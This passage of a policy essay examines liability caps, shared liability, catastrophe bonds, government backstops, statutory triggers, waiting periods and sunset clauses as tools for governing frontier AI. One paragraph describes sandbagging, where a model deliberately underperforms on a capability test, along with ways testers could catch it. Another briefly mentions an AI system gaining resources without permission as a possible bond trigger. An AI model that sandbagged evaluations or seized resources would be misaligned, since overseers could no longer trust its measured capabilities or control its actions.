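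The insurers in the first layer seem to have understood the risk. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The government's study had put it at once in 20,000. In 1992, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed the accidents that had actually occurred, and the insurers' estimate turned out to be closer. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers can price a new kind of catastrophe if they know it is possible. But policy limits protected them from the largest losses, so they had no reason to set premiums that reflected how bad a meltdown could get.

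### Trout's version for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a similar bargain for frontier developers. It would apply to "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict. It would also be exclusive, so victims could sue the developer but not, for example, a software company that built a product on the developer's model. Exclusive liability would put pressure on the company best placed to prevent the harm, and keep an insurer from paying for the same accident through many customers' policies. Liability would be capped, with compulsory insurance below the cap.

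The cap is the hardest part to defend, since it excuses the developer from paying the full cost of the worst outcomes. Trout answers that bankruptcy already does this, and that a cap well above a developer's assets, backed by insurance, would make more money available to compensate for the harm than there is now. He also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less. But doing less is sometimes the right response. If a model's expected harm is greater than its value, a developer that faced the whole cost would not release it, while a developer protected by a cap might.

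A $200 billion cap would also leave a funding gap, because Trout's later research puts the limit of commercial insurance at $20 billion. If five developers shared the other $180 billion equally, each would owe $36 billion, compared with $158 million per reactor in the nuclear pool. Nuclear operators can promise their pool's money because the pool has many members and each owes a tolerable amount.

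Congress also had more leverage in 1957. Utilities wanted protection from liability before they would build nuclear plants, so Congress could require pooled insurance in return. Frontier AI developers are already building without a liability cap. They would benefit from a cap but be worse off under strict liability, so the bargain depends on Congress passing both measures together and keeping both in force.

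### Would rival developers police each other?

Friedman's alternative is shared residual liability. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Friedman models this on state guaranty funds, through which insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor. He hopes developers would watch one another, share safety research and agree on common precautions, because each could be ruined by another's mistake.

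Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and four rivals are worth $50 billion each.

| | Expected loss without shared liability | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | $20 million | $20 million |
| Each rival | $0 | $50 million |
| All five together | $20 million | $220 million |
| Society | $1 billion | $1 billion |

A precaution that removes the risk for $150 million is now worth buying for the industry as a whole, but still not for the developer or any single rival. At least three rivals would have to contribute, and each would prefer that the others paid. If the precaution cost $500 million, it would still be worth buying for society, but the five companies would not buy it even if they cooperated perfectly.

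An agreement among developers could solve the free-riding, and Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from antitrust law to allow one. Such agreements could cover outside audits or sharing tools that detect dangerous behavior. But companies that share the cost of a disaster can also pay less by making liability harder to prove. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both began to come out. Trout recounts that other nuclear operators pressed for a settlement and the case ended abruptly.

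After the accident, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police each other by inspecting and grading plants. It once told a company's board and the NRC that the company's two top executives had ignored warnings, which led to their dismissal. Shared payments don't explain why operators began policing each other. Congress had introduced the payments in 1975, at up to $5 million per reactor, but operators founded the institute only after the accident had frightened the whole industry. Trout also credits the standing threat of tougher regulation. He doubts that shared liability alone would make AI developers cooperate, and would rather have them own an insurer together.

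Sharing the bill also creates moral hazard, because a developer might count on its rivals to pay for part of its mistakes. Friedman would limit this by making the responsible developer use up its own money first, and by charging riskier companies a larger share of any bill. The formula for those shares might use computing power, the number of parameters in a model, and revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so a developer could lower its share by shrinking but not by testing its models more carefully. To reward careful testing, the formula would need to include some measure of safety, which someone would have to check.

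I think the commitment problem is a more serious weakness. After a $1 trillion disaster, the government would have to bankrupt four developers that had done nothing wrong, which would ruin much of the country's AI industry while China's was unaffected. Developers can foresee that the government wouldn't do this. Smaller annual payments, as in the nuclear system, would be more believable but would also give rivals less reason to watch each other. The scheme also needs a statute, and courts willing to hold the developer that caused the disaster liable, because otherwise there is no unpaid bill for the others to share.

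### Borrowing the money from investors first

A catastrophe bond collects the money before the disaster. Insurers already use such bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes a version for AI.

A developer would set up a separate legal entity to issue the bond. Hedge funds and other large investors would buy it, and the entity would keep their money in safe assets. Every year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, much like an insurance premium. If no catastrophe happened before the bond matured, the investors would get their money back. If one did, the entity would use some or all of that money to pay for the damage. The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt, which is an advantage over both liability and an underfunded insurer.

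The contract has to define a catastrophe, and Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger. Court-awarded damages are an accurate measure but a slow one. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would release the money quickly, if anyone can find an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. The third option is a total for AI-related losses across the industry, which avoids arguments about whose model was responsible but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. They suggest combining triggers, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it, though the payout would then depend on courts again.

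The proposal assumes that investors in the bonds would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand four to six times that amount on top because the risk is so uncertain, making the coupon 10% to 14%. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could together support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even that is less than 1% of a $1 trillion loss, so the bonds would be more useful for providing information than for covering a catastrophe.

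The public could take a rising yield as a warning that investors were getting nervous, and a failed sale might mean that the risk was worse than developers had admitted. But these signals would be hard to interpret. On other catastrophe bonds, the extra payment has been roughly two to five times the expected loss. At the low end of that range, a 14% coupon would mean that investors expected to lose almost 5% a year, not 2%. Investors might also avoid the bonds because an AI disaster would probably lower the value of their technology shares too. Outsiders would learn more by comparing developers' yields than by looking at any one yield.

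To reward safety, the coupon would include a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's precautions. But the sums are too small to matter much. Even a developer that paid nothing would save only $10 million a year, which is not enough to pay for the $150 million precaution in the earlier example.

Developers could issue these bonds voluntarily to protect themselves from lawsuits. Reti and Weil say regulators could also require the bonds as a condition of a license, but the United States doesn't license frontier developers, so Congress or a state would first have to pass a law. After that, the system would rely mostly on investors and auditors, and a president could not easily stop a payout from money already set aside under a private contract.

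### When taxpayers stand behind the insurers

Governments often cover losses beyond what insurers can pay. The 2002 Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires US commercial property and casualty insurers to offer terrorism cover, though nobody has to buy it. InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains that the Treasury would pay part of the insurers' losses after an attack. The Treasury would later recover some of this money. *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*, from the Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry lobby, presents this as protection for taxpayers.

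Federal terrorism insurance payments start only after the Treasury secretary certifies that an act of terrorism took place and losses pass a threshold. This has never happened, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. An equivalent official for AI would have a harder job, since *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. If terrorists used a model to design a virus, both the terrorism program and an AI program might apply, or the officials running each might expect the other program to pay.

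Congress also has to keep renewing the program. When it lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect at once, and terrorism cover became practically unavailable, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. The current program expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and the Senate unanimously passed its own version in September, so the two chambers still had to settle the differences. Builders and lenders depend on the cover and lobby for it, which helps explain the lopsided votes.

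Economists mainly object to such programs because people who expect a rescue take less care. The terrorism program charges insurers nothing in advance, and Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, cites research by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky that found signs of this moral hazard among American insurers when compared with insurers in similar programs abroad. Price-Anderson also once included a government guarantee, for a fee based on a reactor's maximum power. Trout points out that this fee gave operators no reason to run the reactor more safely. Congress later phased out most of the guarantee in favor of the shared charges.

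Even if the backstop were abolished, though, people would still expect a rescue. A government cannot credibly promise to abandon a vital industry, just as it cannot credibly promise to leave houses on a flood plain undefended. Within two weeks of the September 11 attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability for them to the insurance they already had, and offered the industry $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, although no existing law required it to. If a rescue is likely anyway, the government may do better to promise it in advance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that the government can then ask for something in return, such as security measures, disclosure or premiums.

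That is a good argument if the government collects. If it gives the guarantee and lets the conditions lapse, it will make the problem worse. An explicit guarantee would also bring nervous insurers back into the market, as guarantees did for terrorism and nuclear power. Both of those programs were meant to keep an activity going, but someone who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous to insure may prefer that insurers stay away.

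Congress would therefore still make the most important decisions under any of these schemes. It sets the caps and renews the guarantees, and after a disaster it can rescue a company or cut its liability, whatever the law said before.

### Harm that no later payment can deter

Once a disaster is large enough to ruin everyone who would have to pay for it, making it ten times worse costs them nothing more. Shared liability and insurance raise this threshold but don't remove it. Human extinction is far above it, and Trout notes that even governments are judgment-proof against extinction, meaning they couldn't pay the damages. Catastrophe bonds can't price extinction either, because investors would lose everything whether or not they had bought the bonds. The threat of having to pay also doesn't restrain a founder who is sure that nothing will go wrong.

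Charging developers before a disaster could address such risks, since they would have to pay even if they thought the danger was imaginary. Weil would charge them after a smaller accident, through punitive damages for near misses. Trout would charge them a compulsory fee, equal to the expected harm, before each large training run. If experts put the chance of a $100 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $10 billion. Some of the money would go to safety research.

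A survey of experts, including those who work for the developers, would supply the probabilities. Respondents would also predict one another's answers, and they would earn more for an answer that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. In theory, someone who expects most others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too. Developers would want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's answers when setting its fee, and heavily fining anyone who colludes.

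Experts can still be wrong even when the payments reward them for being honest. If they changed their estimate to 1 in a million, the fee would fall to $100 million. Officials would also have to put a value on each disaster, choose the questions, run the survey every year or so, and stop developers from training a model until they had paid. This is the only scheme for tail losses that could charge developers for the risk of extinction, but it also requires more from government than any of the others.

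## Can a law be written to take effect without a fresh decision?

A legislature that doubts its successors can try to make their decisions for them, by writing a law whose rules wait for a trigger instead of another vote. Any trigger has four parts:

1. Something to measure, such as a date, a deficit or a score on a test.
2. Somebody who certifies that the measurement has met the law's condition.
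3. A consequence that follows.
4. A way to cancel the consequence, if only by passing another law.

People can exercise discretion at all four points, as the United States found when it tried to make budget cuts automatic.

### Budget cuts that Congress kept cancelling

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a maximum federal deficit for each year, falling from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If the projected deficit was too high, the president had to cut spending across the board, a procedure known as sequestration. One of the act's sponsors later said that the aim was to frighten Congress into a compromise, never to make the cuts.

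The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) describes how the act worked. The deficit was measured by a forecast made each August, so an agency could delay a payment until after the count, and the government could sell an asset to make one year look better. The Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, reviewed two sets of forecasts and told the president how much to cut. The cuts fell unevenly because the act exempted Social Security, Medicaid and many other programs, whose supporters then had less reason to compromise. Congress could also suspend the limits in a recession.

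The first cuts, of about $11.7 billion, came in March 1986. That July the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* that because Congress could remove the Comptroller General from office, he could not give orders to the president. Congress repaired the trigger in 1987 by giving the job of certification to the president's budget office. The same law postponed the deadline for a balanced budget by two years and raised the 1990 deficit target from $36 billion to $100 billion. The actual deficit in 1990 was about $221 billion, and Congress then gave up on fixed targets.

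Congress tried again in 2011. A bipartisan committee had to find $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years, or automatic cuts, known as sequestration, would begin in January 2013. The committee failed. Congress delayed the cuts by two months and then let them happen, and President Obama ordered about $85 billion of them on March 1, 2013. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the only significant earlier use of sequestration was in 1986. Starting in December 2013, Congress passed four laws that relaxed the limits on annual spending. It also extended the cuts to Medicare several times, because on paper the savings helped pay for other things.

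A third law, the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, has never produced a cut. The budget office keeps a running total of what new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit, and if the total is positive at the end of a session, the president has 14 days to order cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 laws between 2010 and 2025 whose costs Congress wholly or partly left out of the total. Five more laws reset the total to zero.

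The latest reset shows how easy an override can be. The tax and spending law of July 2025 was so expensive that it would normally have led to cuts of up to $200 billion, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*. Republicans had passed it through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Cancelling the cuts took 60 votes because senators could have objected to a waiver inside a reconciliation bill, as the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* explains. Lawmakers put the waiver in the bill that ended the government shutdown in November 2025, which needed 60 votes anyway, as Romina Boccia of the Cato Institute explained in the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits*. Once senators had agreed to reopen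 the government, adding one sentence to the bill took almost no extra effort.

### The hazardous-waste hammer

In 1984 Congress passed the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments to force the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act. The agency had been years late with rules on hazardous waste, and many members of Congress no longer trusted it to write strict ones. The law required the EPA to set treatment standards for one group of wastes after another. If it had set no standard for a waste by May 8, 1990, nobody could bury that waste.

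People called this a hammer. It gave companies a reason to want the agency's rule on time, because having no rule would have been worse for them than almost any rule the agency might write. Under an ordinary deadline, companies gain from obstruction because they can carry on as before until the rule arrives.

Two earlier deadlines, in 1988 and 1989, came with a "soft hammer". If the agency missed them, companies could keep burying untreated waste in better-built landfills, provided they certified that no practical treatment was available. The agency left many wastes without standards at those deadlines but finished setting the standards by the hard deadline in 1990. This is fairly close to a controlled comparison, although the agency had also had more time by then.

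The hammer could force the EPA to write a rule, but it couldn't ensure that the rule was good. The EPA extended the deadline for some wastes because treatment plants lacked capacity, and in 1992 a federal appeals court held that parts of the 1990 rule did not meet the statute's requirements. For AI, the danger is that an agency facing such a deadline would approve whatever test was available.

### Sanctions and abortion bans

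The UN Security Council agreed in 2015 to lift its sanctions on Iran as part of a deal limiting the country's nuclear program. Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back, so Resolution 2231 allowed the sanctions to return without a new vote. If a country in the deal complained that Iran was seriously breaking it, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so restore the sanctions.

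France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained on August 28, 2025. On September 19, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions off, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later. The sanctions returned on the night of September 27.

An earlier attempt, in 2020, had failed. The United States had left the nuclear deal in 2018 but argued that it could still use the procedure because the resolution listed it as a participant. Nearly every other Council member rejected this, and other governments ignored the US announcement that the sanctions were back. The resolution had removed discretion over what would happen once the procedure was triggered, but it had not settled who could trigger it. Even in 2025, Russia and China denied that the sanctions had legally returned, and no automatic procedure could make them enforce the measures.

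American states have used triggers to prepare for a change in constitutional law. When the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* on June 24, 2022, 13 states had already passed bans that would take effect if the Court ended that right. South Dakota passed the oldest of these in 2005.

The bans in South Dakota, Kentucky and Louisiana took effect automatically as soon as the Court ruled. Others needed an official to certify the ruling, which Missouri's attorney general did within minutes. North Dakota's attorney general also certified the ruling quickly, but a judge found that he had acted too early because the Supreme Court had issued only its opinion, not its formal judgment. Another ruling then blocked the ban before it took effect. Courts in Utah and Wyoming blocked those states' bans within days on state constitutional grounds.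 Lawyers were able to dispute whether the condition had been met even though it was a famous court decision.

### Why some triggers held

The waste law put pressure on an agency that had no power to cancel the ban. The agency could relieve that pressure only by writing the standards, which was what Congress wanted. The budget laws put pressure on Congress, which mostly changed the law rather than make unpopular choices about taxes and spending.

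Triggers can also stay in force when the people who could cancel them disagree. Keeping sanctions off Iran would have required the consent of Britain and France, which wanted them reimposed. The 2013 budget cuts went ahead because a Republican House and a Democratic Senate could not agree on a replacement. Rogoff made the same point about central banks.

The abortion laws are weaker evidence than they seem. In most of the 13 states, the party that had passed the ban was still in power and still wanted it. The trigger let legislators act early, but it did not have to bind anyone who had changed their mind. AI safety laws would need triggers that still work when legislators regret having passed them.

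Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest what an AI trigger should target. If a law stopped a frontier developer from releasing a model, the developer would ask Congress to cancel it. With a hammer, Congress could instead ban the release of new frontier models after a certain date unless an agency had published a testing standard, and developers would then press the agency to publish one. Developers would have to believe that Congress would keep the date. Waste companies had little hope of getting Congress to change the 1990 deadline, whereas AI developers have more money and a better argument, because they can cite competition with China.

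### Computing power as a trigger

The best-known trigger in AI law is in the European Union's AI Act. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model, the act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

Computing power is easy to measure, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. No official has to decide that the model is dangerous. But the developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, or change the threshold.

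The measurement also becomes less accurate over time. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. Two years after a developer trained a model with 10²⁵ operations, another could match it with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ and stay well below the line. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, adds that reasoning models have weakened the link between training and capability, and that newer proposals instead use a company's total spending on AI research or computing.

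Somebody therefore has to keep the law up to date. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, examined eight EU digital laws and found that only the Commission could start a revision of any of them. The AI Act lists developments that might justify changing it, such as technological breakthroughs, and the enacted text is that the Commission "shall, if necessary" propose revisions in response. Schrepel objects that the Commission "may" propose them and doesn't have to. The enacted wording is different, but it supports his conclusion almost as well because the Commission judges what is necessary.

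Schrepel would let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups start a review once a set threshold was met. If each of three bodies had a 60% chance of acting when it should, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one acted would be 94%. Needless reviews would also become more likely. If each body had a 5% chance of starting one in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 14%. That seems acceptable when the only consequence is a review, but it would be a serious drawback if each body could take a model off the market.

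### Start dates that moved

A start date is the simplest trigger for a law because nobody has to certify that it has arrived. Even so, two of the most important AI laws did not take effect on their start dates.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026. In May 2026, before the act's duties had applied to anyone, the legislature replaced it with the milder law now in dispute.

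The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the rules once it had confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with a final date in case it never did. Parliament and the member states accepted a delay but replaced the Commission's confirmation with fixed dates of December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

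Laws are especially vulnerable just before they take effect. Companies can still avoid the whole cost of complying, and few people have yet built a business or a career around the rules. To protect the start date, a legislature could bring part of the law into force immediately, so that some auditors and officials already depend on it. It could also add a hammer provision that burdens the companies helping to write the standards if those standards are late.

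These delays mostly affected rules on discrimination and product safety. EU obligations for the largest general-purpose models began to apply on schedule in August 2025, despite industry requests for a pause.

### Capability thresholds and cheap compliance

Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, so many safety researchers would rather use capability itself as the trigger. In 2024, Holden Karnofsky described such rules as "if-then commitments": if a model can do some dangerous thing, its developer must have a certain safeguard in place or hold the model back. Several companies had already put similar pause conditions in their policies. California's SB 53 partly turns these into law by requiring large developers to publish their thresholds and follow them. But each developer chooses its own condition and consequence, and can revise them if it publishes its reasons.

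In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation to block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Somebody would have to judge whether the improvements matched. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects disputes over such judgments to be unavoidable because people know so little about assessing these risks. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research.

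*Automated Compliance* proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. The trigger would depend on the cost of obeying the rule rather than on the danger. The paper's two authors are on opposite sides of the debate over how soon to regulate AI.

Their example is a ban on exporting, without permission, a model that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The ban would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined, in the secretary's "reasonable discretion", that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to be available to every company for no more than $10,000 per model, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each.

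The second condition would be very hard to prove. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an evaluator would have to run it on about 300 of them and catch every one. Nobody has 300 separate models of that kind. An evaluator could make variants of a few models, but a test that catches one variant will probably catch the others, so they would provide much less evidence than separate models. The secretary would have to decide on incomplete evidence, and a secretary who disliked the rule could reasonably wait indefinitely.

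The paper acknowledges that a dangerous capability might arrive before the cheap test does, and suggests that the law might create a market for such tests. A startup could plausibly develop them to sell, but a frontier developer would have an incentive not to release a good test, since doing so would bring the rule into force. A final date, like the one the Commission proposed for its high-risk rules, would remove much of the problem. The rule would start when a cheap test existed or on the final date, whichever came first.

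These triggers suit rules that require paperwork or testing. They don't help with rules whose burden is delay, because AI can't make a waiting period pass faster.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposes such a rule to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. After training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

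The waiting period requires much less from government than licensing does. No official has to approve the model, and the wait happens even if the agency does nothing. It also ends automatically, so an inactive agency would cause a delay of 60 to 90 days and no more. Because the wait would apply to every frontier developer, it would be a poor tool for punishing a particular company. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says limits on computing power have the same advantage over case-by-case judgments of risk. Developers might value that advantage after the export controls of June 2026.

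The agency would still have to decide what "significantly" means. If it chose a 10% improvement on some index, a developer could train five models in a row, each 9% better than the last, and end up 54% ahead without ever waiting. The agency should therefore compare each new model with the best one that has already completed a wait. The AI Futures Project's simpler rule would allow AI research only with models that finished training at least some number of months earlier, perhaps nine. Inspectors would still have to work out whether a model was helping with research, but nobody would have to decide how capable it was.

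The delay might be modest. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The total delay is longer than one wait because the wait recurs with each generation of models, but it is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they do not independently confirm each other. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but by these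 estimates his rule would not provide that much time unless the agency lengthened the wait.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which is shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that 14-day waits over six generations of models would total 84 days, and called the offer hopelessly inadequate. His figure is a rough forecast, but he is right that Anthropic could wait longer without anyone's permission. A law would remove the company's main reason not to, because its American rivals would have to wait as well.

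### Drafting a capability trigger

Suppose Congress wanted a rule triggered by a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. A first draft might read:

> If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model makes untrained people at least 50% more likely to complete a set of laboratory tasks than people with only the internet, its developer may not release it until the Secretary approves its safeguards.

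The tasks would be harmless but require similar skills. All four parts of a trigger are present, since Congress can always cancel the rule with another law. The draft would fail quickly.

#### The developer games the test

Suppose 20% of people complete the tasks using only the internet, so the rule should catch any model that raises the figure to 30% or more. A dangerous model raises it to 36%. The developer tests the model on two groups of 50 people, one with the model and one without. Results from groups this small vary a lot by chance, so the model would pass about 28% of the time. If the developer could run the test three times and submit only the best result, the model would pass about 63% of the time.

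The best reply is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer could not release the model unless the test ruled out a 50% increase with 95% confidence. The table gives approximate chances of passing for the dangerous model and for a harmless one that doesn't help people at all.

| Rule | People in each group | Harmless model passes | Dangerous model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless the test finds a 50% increase | 50 | 83% | 28% |
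| No release unless the test rules out a 50% increase | 50 | 25% | 1% |
| No release unless the test rules out a 50% increase | 400 | 87% | Less than 1% |

Under the second version, a small test would stop most harmless models, so a developer with a safe model would gladly pay for a bigger test. The drawback is the cost of testing 800 people, which would be trivial for OpenAI but not for a small company.

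A larger sample doesn't help if the developer has trained the model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The tester would need to choose the version of the model, remove its safeguards and train it further on similar tasks to bring out hidden abilities. The AI Futures Project thinks this would probably catch sandbagging if AI auditors also searched the developer's training records for signs of it. The law should also make developers register every test in advance and report all the results.

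#### The official delays

Under the first draft, nothing happens until the secretary makes a finding. A secretary who wanted the model on the market could ask for more studies while the developer released it.

Reversing the burden of proof partly fixes this, since no release could go ahead without a test result. But a secretary with a grudge against one company could then block its models by not processing the paperwork.

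The test result should therefore take effect without the secretary's signature. A laboratory chosen at random from a licensed list would run the test and publish the result, which would decide whether the developer could release the model. An official who disagreed would have 30 days to persuade a court. Officials could not release a dangerous model or block a safe one by doing nothing. As with the hazardous-waste hammer, if the government refused to license any laboratories, nobody could release a new frontier model, so developers would demand that it license some.

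Under *Bowsher*, Congress could not have its own auditors license the testing laboratories, so the executive branch would probably choose them, and it could choose lax ones. The executive branch could also decline to punish a developer that ignored a bad result, just as it declined to enforce the law against TikTok. If state attorneys general could also sue, the developer would be less likely to escape punishment.

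#### The legislature suspends the rule

The first time the rule stopped a major release, the developer would ask Congress for relief. Congress could grant it by adding a sentence to the next funding bill, and no wording in the original law can prevent that.

A legislature can still make the rule less attractive to suspend. The rule should hold back only the new model and leave older ones on sale, so customers keep the products they already use. It should also allow limited release to vetted users. The 1985 budget act might have lasted longer if it had required smaller cuts each year, and an AI rule that required less would give Congress less reason to repeal it.

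The law could also let the president suspend the rule for one model for 60 days, but only after publishing the test results and the reasons. A government in a hurry would probably use this exception before asking Congress for a repeal. The exception could not cover publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall them when the 60 days are over.

States could provide a further backup by passing the same rule, written to apply whenever the federal one is suspended. The abortion trigger laws show that states can keep such a rule on the books for years. Congress would then have to override state law openly as well as suspend its own rule. It could do both in one bill, but overriding state law would start a fight over preemption, which legislators try to avoid when they suspend a rule through an inconspicuous sentence in a funding bill.

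## Do expiry dates make AI safety laws stronger or weaker?

A sunset clause makes a law end automatically unless legislators renew it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, explains that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in this default, but that the difference matters a great deal because legislation is so hard to pass.

An expiry date can let a minority of senators end a law they couldn't repeal. Suppose 55 senators support a law that makes developers test their models, and 45 oppose it. If the law is permanent, the 45 can't repeal it. If it expires this year, they can end it by blocking a vote on renewal, because it usually takes 60 votes to end debate. Elbridge Gerry used this logic in the first Congress to argue for an expiry date on an import tax. Without one, he said, the president or a single chamber could block its repeal.

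An expiry date weakens safety when it ends a testing duty, because developers can then skip the tests. It helps safety when it ends a liability cap or a ban on state law, because victims can then sue for more and states can regulate again. People who doubt that Congress will act should therefore want expiry dates on such exemptions but not on safety duties.

### The case for an end date

Gersen thinks temporary laws suit new, poorly understood risks because legislators will know more in three years than they do now. If the public overestimates a danger after a frightening event and demands action, a temporary law lets Congress act without being stuck with the result. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest if they will need the same legislators' votes again.

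Congress doesn't always use what it learns, though. It extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. From 1976 onward, about half the states passed laws that subjected agencies or regulations to periodic review and expiry. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi concluded that these laws had removed only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, likewise argued that expiry dates tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

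A temporary law can produce misleading evidence about its own effectiveness. Gersen notes that if compliance is expensive and companies expect the law to lapse, they will change their behavior less than they would under a permanent law. An AI developer, for example, has little reason to rebuild its security around rules that might be gone in three years. The law then looks ineffective, and Congress may let it expire for that reason.

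Congress can also review a law without letting it expire. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have required officials to recommend updates to its key definitions every year starting in 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The more practical argument for a sunset is that it helps a bill pass, because opponents have less to lose. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel studied bills in the 2007–2008 Congress and found that including a sunset made passage more likely. If a permanent law requiring safety audits had a 20% chance of passing and a three-year version had a 40% chance, the permanent version would provide an average of 2.4 years of audits over the next 12 years, assuming nobody repealed it. The temporary version would provide more only if each renewal were more than about 54% likely to succeed, assuming that a lapsed law never came back.

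That comparison changes if most of the danger comes early. People who expect the critical period for AI to fall within the next three years should prefer the temporary law, because it is twice as likely as a permanent one to be in force during that period. They would have more reason to hold out for a permanent law if they expected the danger to grow for a decade.

The US ban on certain assault weapons shows the drawback of agreeing to an expiry date. Congress passed the ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit. President Bush said he would sign a renewal, but Congress never sent him one, and the ban expired in September 2004 without its opponents having to win a repeal vote.

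### Two security laws that lapsed

In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to set security standards for chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. It gave the program an end date and kept extending it. By 2023 the program covered about 3,200 facilities. That July the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. Supporters in the Senate tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, and the program expired on July 28.

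Inspectors could no longer enforce the standards, though plants could keep their existing precautions voluntarily. The department also stopped checking people with access to dangerous chemicals against the government's terrorist watch list. It had been checking about 9,000 names a month. Two years later, Congress had still not revived the program. The harm is hard to measure because attacks on chemical plants are very rare with or without inspections. But almost the whole House had voted to keep the program shortly before it lapsed, so the lapse clearly didn't reflect a decision that it was useless.

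The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies antitrust and liability protections, as Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) explains, when they share information about cyberthreats with the government. It had a ten-year limit, and it expired on the night a government shutdown began, as Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025) reported. Its history since then has been a series of short extensions:

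- **October 1, 2025:** The law lapsed.
- **November 2025:** Congress extended it to January 30, 2026, in the deal that reopened the government.
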